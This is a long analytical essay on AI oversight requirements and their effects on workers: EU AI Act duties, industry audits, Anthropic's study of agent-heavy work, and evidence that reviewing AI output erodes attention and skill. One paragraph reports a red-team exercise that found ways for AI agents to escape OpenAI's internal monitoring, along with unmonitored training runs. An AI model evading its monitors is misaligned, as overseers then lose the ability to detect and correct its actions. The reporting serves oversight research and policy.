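A recording requirement seems to work better when people cannot easily produce the record without doing the work. A surgical team that asks about allergies aloud has done most of the check before anyone ticks the box, but a coordinator who fills in the form afterwards can tick it from memory or habit. Timing also mattered in the accountability experiments, where warning people beforehand that they would have to give reasons worked better than asking for reasons afterwards.

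The examiner must also be able to tell a good record from an empty one, and there should be consequences both for approving what should be rejected and for rejecting what should be approved. American banks had strong reasons to avoid missing a criminal but little reason to spare an honest customer. Similarly, someone reviewing AI outputs who is blamed for every harmful output she approves but never for a good one she rejects would learn to reject too much. If her employer mainly complains about delays, she will have an incentive to approve too much. She will also know what her audience wants to hear, and people who know this tend to respond to accountability by agreeing instead of thinking carefully.

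People can also learn from the records they keep when they get feedback on them. The WHO project told hospitals what they were getting wrong before asking them to change, and Italian regulators now tell banks what became of their reports. If the only reader is an auditor who checks that every field is full, people learn how to complete the form.

Recording and checking also take time from the rest of the work. The surgical checklist takes little time, and that time goes to the check itself. For a reviewer who has ten minutes, a record that shows an expert how she reached her decision is more useful than a tick but takes longer to write, so it may use up more of those minutes. Whether that is a good use of her time depends on how much of her thinking she does while writing.

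## What do AI oversight rules ask of people, and how is their work already changing?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed oversight requirements for AI. It became law in 2024, but its duties to log and supervise high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. In the United States, six large technology companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Some people's jobs have already changed, because AI now writes text and code faster than they can read it.

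### The EU's duties, job by job

The logging and supervision duties apply to AI uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants is therefore the deployer of a high-risk system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, contains the rules on how the provider must build the software.

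The table shows what the main duties would mean for this employer. The Act lets deployers decide how to organise the work, so the job holders listed are those who would probably do it.

| Duty | Task | Likely job holder |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keep the software's automatic records for at least six months | IT administrator |
| Human oversight | Understand the software's limits, interpret its rankings and overrule them when necessary | Recruiter |
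| Monitoring | Watch for risks, report them, and suspend the software if it may be dangerous or discriminatory | Recruitment manager |
| Input data | Make sure that any data the employer controls is relevant and representative | HR analyst |
| Information | Tell applicants that the employer uses the software in decisions about them | HR or legal officer |

The software does most of the logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later trace risks and monitor how the system worked. The recruiter doesn't have to type anything, so logging takes no time away from judging candidates. If the software also records her clicks, the log may show that she accepted a ranking ten seconds after opening it, which would give an auditor good reason to doubt that she read the CVs. But a ten-minute gap would not prove that she had read them, because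 she might have been on the phone.

Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the provider, which must supply the software in a form that lets the recruiter understand what it can and cannot do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The software must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments did not change this sentence, as the updated text quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

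Of these conditions, authority may change the recruiter's job the most. If she needs her manager's signature to overrule a ranking but not to accept one, she hardly has that authority. Support could reasonably include enough time for review, but the Act sets no minimum. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter full authority and 300 rankings to review each morning, and plausibly claim to have met every condition except perhaps support.

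For most high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to check every output or record reasons for accepting it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The system's log must identify the people who verified the result. Police who run such searches on recorded footage must also document each use in the case file and report to the authorities every year.

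The recruiter's own paperwork could therefore be light. But her employer must be able to show that it complied, and breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show that the recruiter is responsible for overseeing the software, but not that she has the training or the power to overrule it. The article also says that a company needs an approved note explaining why each system is or is not high-risk, so even a company with no high-risk systems may have something to write.

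The obvious way to fill the gap is with training certificates, a written description of the recruiter's powers and a record of each time she overruled the software. These are all sensible, but Article 26 does not specify how many are enough. Banks facing similar uncertainty documented more than the law required. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could prevent some of this excess documentation if they specify what an employer can safely leave out.

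The duty to monitor has a different weakness, in that it gives a busy department a reason not to look very hard for problems. This is the opposite of the incentive that made American banks report too much. If the employer has reason to think the software may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must promptly tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the software until the matter is resolved. A recruiter who notices that the software ranks older applicants lower could therefore leave her department without its main tool in the middle of a hiring round, though this is the right outcome if the software is discriminating.

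Banks will probably notice less change than other employers. Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them, and keep AI logs with their existing documentation. This avoids duplication, but it also makes a loan officer's checks on an AI system part of the bank's existing compliance records, which staff will handle with whatever habits they already have.

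### When the duties begin

Duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

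Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI in an informed way. At first, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could. Since July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support" it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on small companies. The change also makes compliance easier to prove, because a company can document a course much more easily than it can document that anyone learned to recognise a bad output.

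High-risk systems lawfully put on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of the system, including copies sold later. If one CV-ranking product first goes on sale in November 2027 and a rival follows in January 2028, two recruiters could be doing the same job in 2029, but only the one using the newer product would have a legally required oversight role. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

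In medicine, the new duties will apply to only some AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the device itself, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the device. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may well fall outside that definition. For covered devices, the Commission can narrow some of the provider's duties, including those on logging and human oversight, where existing product law protects patients at least as well. It cannot narrow Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to assign trained people with authority to overrule the system.

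The 2026 amendments also let officials from the Commission's AI Office ask staff to explain facts or documents during an inspection and record the answers. These powers help an examiner check more than the paperwork, because a recruiter who has to explain aloud why she accepted a ranking will find it harder to hide that she never looked at it. However, the Office supervises only certain systems, chiefly those built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Most employers will answer to national authorities instead.

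### The American accord and outside assessors

The American commitments fall more on the companies that develop AI or make its chips than on the offices that use it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is voluntary but now has deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

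Auditors hired in December may therefore have to begin before they know exactly which standards to apply. Hiring them early makes some practical sense, because they need time to learn how a company works. But in the meantime, as with the visit-coding rules, different auditors may rely on their own interpretations.

AI companies have also added checks that no law requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Staff must also write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a researcher who wants colleagues to try a new model, this means more paperwork and a delay. It may also prompt more thought about the risks, since someone has to set out what could go wrong before people start using the model.

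Some of the companies have let outsiders watch their work directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR and three other organisations that will work inside the company on agreed topics. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

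An earlier test at OpenAI shows what this kind of access can add. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The monitoring records alone would not have revealed this gap, because unmonitored runs raise no alarms. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

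### A company where agents work longer hours than people

For most office workers, the more immediate change is the amount of AI output. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and uses it in most of its own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines the company's employment records with data on AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job applicants, and interviews with 17 employees.

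By August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees ran directly were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers assumed a 40-hour week for employees, added up the hours of agents working in parallel, and left out any wait longer than 30 minutes (Park, 2026, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study). An average employee therefore had about 240 agent hours a week to direct. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. These figures exclude agents that run without an employee in the session.

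People could not keep up with the agents, which spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person to answer, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One engineer complained that agents asked for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, so the engineer had to read each request to decide which ones to ignore.

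Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for several departments, and the table compares them with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
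|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Across the non-technical departments, reading it all would take an estimated half of the working week, but nobody measured how much employees actually read. Much of it may not have needed reading, since a lawyer can skip discarded drafts of a contract and an engineer can often learn more by running a program than by reading it.

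Still, by this estimate, an engineer in such a company who read for all 40 hours of the week would get through less than a tenth of the text. If a rule required people to read every output, engineers could comply honestly only by giving up most of their agents' output. Otherwise they would be signing for text they hadn't read, as some doctors did with body systems they hadn't examined. The EU's more general duty of oversight avoids this problem, but it leaves employers to decide which outputs need a person's attention.

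### Managing the agents

Employees responded by building ways to manage the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. This includes writing standing instructions, planning a job for several agents, setting up a dashboard to watch them, and having one agent review another's output. Some employees gave their agents performance reviews, and one used an agent to sort requests from other agents.

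Meta-work, which means organising agents rather than doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions with Claude between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The share was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort a sample of 2,000 chats into the two kinds of work, based on one-line summaries. With a sample of that size, such a large rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Misclassification is a bigger worry, since one line may not show whether "review the test results" meant checking an agent or doing the engineer's own job.

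The 22% is also a share of sessions, not of working hours, and it does not measure verification. An engineer who writes better instructions for an agent is delegating. If the engineer sets one agent to check another, that is arranging oversight, but perhaps no person does any of the checking. The study does not separate these activities, so it cannot show how much more checking people did.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. But even technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. The researchers suggest that people were spending more time on strategy decisions, which they still had to talk through with each other.

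At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about safety, finds this worrying because senior engineers were once junior ones. Interviewers also paid more attention to candidates' autonomy and judgment, and relatively less to their knowledge of a particular technical field. In an earlier Anthropic study of its staff, one engineer said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Such questions are one way novices pick up what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

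### When private work becomes a problem

In the finding closest to the history of medical records, Wilmers and colleagues write that private work, in unrecorded meetings and direct messages, is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". An agent that prepares a colleague for a meeting can use a decision recorded in a shared channel, but not one that two people made over lunch. Employees who want their agents to be useful therefore have a reason to put more of their work in writing.

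The result resembles what Power described in audited organisations, where people rearrange their work to leave evidence. But at Anthropic the reader is often an AI agent that needs the information to do a job, which may lead to better records. If an employee leaves out an important reason, the agent may do the wrong thing the same day and she will find out, whereas a doctor who pasted a normal throat examination into a note might never hear about it.

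There are also drawbacks. People often share doubts in private before they are ready to defend them, and a junior employee may prefer to ask a basic question where only one person can see it. Some of these conversations will not happen if they have to take place in a searchable channel. The study does not show how common this is, and Wilmers and colleagues did not report that the company had forbidden private messages. The pressure they describe seems to have come from how the work was organised rather than from a formal rule.

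Other people can also later read records made for agents. A channel full of reasons and half-finished ideas would be useful to an auditor, an investigator or the other side in a lawsuit. Once employees realise this, they might start writing for those readers too, as doctors did.

### How far the findings apply

Anthropic sells the technology it was studying, so it has an interest in showing that the technology makes people productive. The company published totals and averages but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. It also tripled in size within a year, which would have changed meetings, hiring and management even without AI.

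The researchers partly addressed this problem by following the same people over time. They compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, allowing for fixed differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers produced considerably more code after adopting agents. But the engineers chose when to adopt them, and may have done so just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

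The study also found that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of code that people had no time to read in full. But engineers only remove faults that somebody has noticed, and the finding doesn't show whether reviewers notice them.

Few workplaces use AI this heavily. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers more ordinary ones, through 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. One company moved people toward the tasks that AI could not yet do, according to a quote in Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026). Cawley also reports that employees can feel watched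 when leaders push them to use AI.

That feeling matters here because software that logs an AI system's actions usually also logs something about the person using it. An employer can use the same log to find out whether staff check outputs and whether they use the product enough. A recruiter who suspects that usage is being measured might run every CV through the software and accept most of its rankings to look like an enthusiastic user. The interviews are useful for identifying such possibilities, but not for judging how common they are. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, and with barely more than one interview per company, an executive's view of a reorganisation could easily be taken for the staff's.

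Independent measurements of checking time are scarce, and the most careful one is already old. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Screen recordings showed that, when AI was allowed, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

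That last result is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how long they spend checking AI. Doctors' reports of relief from documentation did not match the software logs either. The 9% figure is a poor guide to the present, because AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025 and people now give them much longer tasks. Programmers might now spend a smaller share of their time checking because the output is better, or a larger share because they have little else left to do.

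### Use or requirement?

Almost all the changes at Anthropic come from using AI rather than from laws. Its employees built dashboards, held more meetings and hired fewer junior engineers because agents were doing more of the work and people's attention was limited. The less private way of working is a borderline case, since an employer's expectations can act like a rule even when unwritten.

The effects of requirements are so far clearest inside the AI companies, where people now write safety cases, prepare for auditors and work alongside outside assessors. But even these companies agreed to the checks voluntarily and were also changing their safety practices for other reasons. In Europe, some employers are presumably preparing for 2027. A company that already has a trained overseer may have appointed one because of the Act, before it applies, or because it feared a serious mistake, and a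 survey that only counted overseers would not show which.

None of the workplace studies described here isolates the effect of a mandate. Wilmers and colleagues compared people with and without agents, and METR compared tasks with and without AI. Neither compared people who had to prove they had checked an output with people who used the same system but only had to check it. Until December 2027, nobody can measure the effect of enforcing the EU's high-risk duties. After that, the exemption for older systems may make a comparison possible, because some recruiters may fall under the new duties while others with similar software and jobs do not. That comparison would need care, because employers that keep an old product may differ in other ways from those that buy a new one.

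## Does checking AI output weaken the skill needed to check it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can take away the practice an operator needs when the automation fails. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machines and take over in an emergency. Emergencies call for more skill than routine operation, but an operator who once adjusted a boiler by hand all day might now touch the controls only twice a year, in emergencies.

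The argument covers three problems. Experienced operators forget skills they no longer practise, and new operators may never learn them. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. The third problem is that even a fully skilled operator can't stay alert for long watching a screen where almost nothing happens. This differs from deskilling because the operator could still do the job if she were paying attention.

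The same mistake can have three different causes. A radiologist who accepts a scan that the software wrongly marked as clear may have forgotten how to find small tumours, may never have learned, or may have stopped looking closely after a thousand correct results.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and the user develops approval fatigue. The agent also changes plans, chooses tools and edits files faster than the user can follow, so the user loses situation awareness (knowing the current state of the work and understanding what it implies). Because the agent does the task, the user gets less practice at it.

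These problems can make each other worse. A user who has lost track of the plan has weaker grounds for approving the next request. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of them, making careful review even harder. This is plausible, but they offer no case where anyone has measured the whole loop.

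Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skill concerns using AI rather than overseeing it. In one study they cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but those people had delegated the writing and were not mainly inspecting it. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately focus on users who are also overseers, which fits an engineer directing agents better than someone whose whole job is to inspect. If delegating the task causes the loss, checking the result carefully might even slow it, so the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that checking AI output weakens the skill needed to check it.

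One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people won't get better at it. The second is more convincing, because reviewers learn a system's typical mistakes by seeing them, and a new model may make different ones.

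Reviewers may also adapt to the usual output and become badly prepared for the rare dangerous one. Someone who finds no errors in 200 outputs has a sensible reason to spend less time on the next. According to AHRQ, the US health research agency, people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They recommend some tools, such as letting a user review a group of related actions together, but argue that an explanation still needs an alert reader and can itself be wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, supports their argument, reporting that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

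Using software for some of the checking is more promising, since a program that confirms that an invoice adds up does not depend on anyone's attention. But software also misses some errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were particularly poor at noticing missing information, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made them good enough to pick out the faulty notes.

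The last objection is that alignment, meaning training AI systems to do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that rules require oversight now, that perfect agents are unrealistic, and that training on people's preferences depends on the judgment that is supposedly declining. But a rule's existence doesn't show that it will stay useful, and their point about preferences doesn't apply to training that relies on other signals, such as whether a proof is valid. Still, better alignment would make errors rarer, but the remaining ones might be just as harmful, so a company could reasonably stop reviewing meeting summaries long before it stopped reviewing payments.

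### Experts without the software

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera passes them.

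Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

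| Period | AI | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects a real loss of ability, it is worrying because the doctors were experienced and missed adenomas can become cancers.

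But something else may also have changed, since the centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients on days with AI. In a randomised trial, the same device had increased detection by about a fifth, so with the same doctors and patients as before, one would expect roughly 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even with the software's help, or the patients or the pace of work had changed on days both with and without AI.

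A heavier workload is a good candidate for such a change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether everyone in the later group without AI was randomly assigned to it.

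The speed of the fall also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue, to rule out other effects of time, that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much within three months. They suspect that reliance on AI made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. That would be a lapse of attention that carried over to the days without AI, and "deskilling" would be a misleading name for it.

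*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, found no such decline. It followed a centre for three years after AI was installed in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. When working without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the installation got better, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it covered only one centre and excluded examinations by novices. It also cannot show whether the doctors would have improved more if they had never used AI.

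In both studies, about half of the examinations after AI was introduced took place without it, so the doctors probably kept practising. Neither study tests what happens when practice almost stops, which was Bainbridge's main worry. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that studies suggesting harm from reliance on AI do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

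For programmers, the evidence on skill loss is mostly self-reported. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff, some engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If they are right, AI has changed how they practise debugging more than how often they do it, though people have misjudged their own work with AI before.

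### People who are still learning

The evidence is stronger for learners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, a difference of about two grades, and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

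Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
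| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, those who kept asking it to fix or check their code may have done so because they were already struggling. Most participants were experienced programmers, so the study shows how people learn an unfamiliar tool, not how a beginner learns to program. It measured knowledge immediately after about half an hour's work. Those who were behind might have caught up within a week, or fallen further behind if they had kept delegating.

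*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether review can replace practice. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

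The agent also summarised what it had done, so its users had the kind of tools that are supposed to make oversight easier. But they learned less from reviewing changes than the other students learned from writing code. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task into the prompt tended to understand least. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, its users did only slightly better, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse.

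The experiment was also short, and nobody told the students in advance that they would have to answer questions or extend their code, so a student who only wanted to finish had little reason to study the agent's work. That may make the result more relevant to ordinary jobs, where people also want to finish, but it doesn't show how much students could learn from review if they knew they would have to explain the code afterwards.

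Longer studies are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. These elite programmers may use AI in ways that complement their practice, or they might improve under almost any conditions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, suggests that how people use AI matters. It tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. Their skill developed less when the help displaced their own reasoning.

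*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the long-term effect remains uncertain. The largest datasets record millions of interactions with AI but not what people learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. An employer that hires fewer juniors, as Anthropic has, may not know for years whether its next senior staff learned enough.

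### Errors that skilled people miss

Reviewers can also miss errors they know how to find. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only five to seven of the 20 physicians dealt adequately with any given error, yet 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. They missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

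These physicians probably thought less critically when reading a fluent draft than they would have when writing their own reply. Nothing suggests that they had forgotten how to answer a patient. The sample was small, and no group answered the same messages unaided, so it is unclear how many errors the drafts added overall.

In the larger experiment in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which involved 223 health professionals, correct AI advice helped greatly with a simulated diagnosis, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper also reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A person who doesn't know how to check something may stop trying, so it can be difficult to tell weak knowledge from weak attention.

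A reviewer may also lack the facts of the case. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so a doctor who uses an AI scribe may recall less about the patient. Even a doctor with excellent clinical judgment could fail to notice that the draft lists the wrong knee if she no longer remembers which one hurt.

Part of the problem is how employers organise the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This is probably a better use of their skill, but they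 would miss new kinds of mistakes that the system made with high confidence.

### A different remedy for each loss

Experts who are losing their skills need to do the work without AI often enough to stay competent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided exercises and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. How often experts need this practice will depend on the skill, and employers may find it hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

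A novice needs more than an occasional day without AI, because she does not yet have a skill to maintain. She has to attempt problems, get some wrong and find out why. An assistant that explains concepts can help, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that she may not need to give up AI completely. For instance, a supervisor could ask her to explain code before she submits it, or to diagnose a fault before the agent repairs it.

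When attention is the problem, more training may do little. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Breaks, shorter shifts and fewer trivial approvals are more likely to help. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This makes it harder to agree without thinking, but it takes nearly as long as doing the task, so employers would have to reserve it for important decisions.

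An employer could waste a lot of effort by training experts who miss errors because they are bored, or by giving more rest to novices who miss them because they have never seen that kind of fault. Seeded errors can show that a reviewer is missing things, but the employer would also need to see her work unaided to know whether she has the skill to find them.

### Expert or signatory?

A duty to verify could protect skill if it makes people engage with work they would otherwise accept. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group with the highest average score consisted of only two programmers. They let the assistant write their code, as the people who delegated everything did, but then asked it questions to understand the result. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who received deliberately faulty AI code reported that it gave them practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs.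 Neither result shows that a workplace rule would have the same effect, because the two programmers chose to ask questions, and the students were describing what they thought they had learned from an exercise built around finding faults.

A rule that requires only a signature gives people much less to practise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal case in which a lawyer filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. Neither the lawyer nor the judge, both qualified to check the citations, caught the error. A second signature can even weaken the first check, if the lawyer expects the judge to look up the cases and the judge assumes that the lawyer already has.

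Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. A duty to check can give a person the formal power to reject an output and a reason to take the job seriously, but it cannot give her knowledge she has lost or never had. If she must check 300 cases a morning, she may also be too tired to use the knowledge she has. She then signs off on decisions she has not really made and takes the blame for them.

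Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a related criticism of government policy. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Such policies may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

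The experiments on missed errors support Green's doubts, but people and AI can also work well together. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers surfaced between screenings no more often than under standard reading. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software's mistakes. But Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight. They would also need to update that evidence from time to time, because the radiologists in such a trial presumably learned to read scans without AI, and their successors may not have.

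## What changes should we expect from AI oversight requirements?

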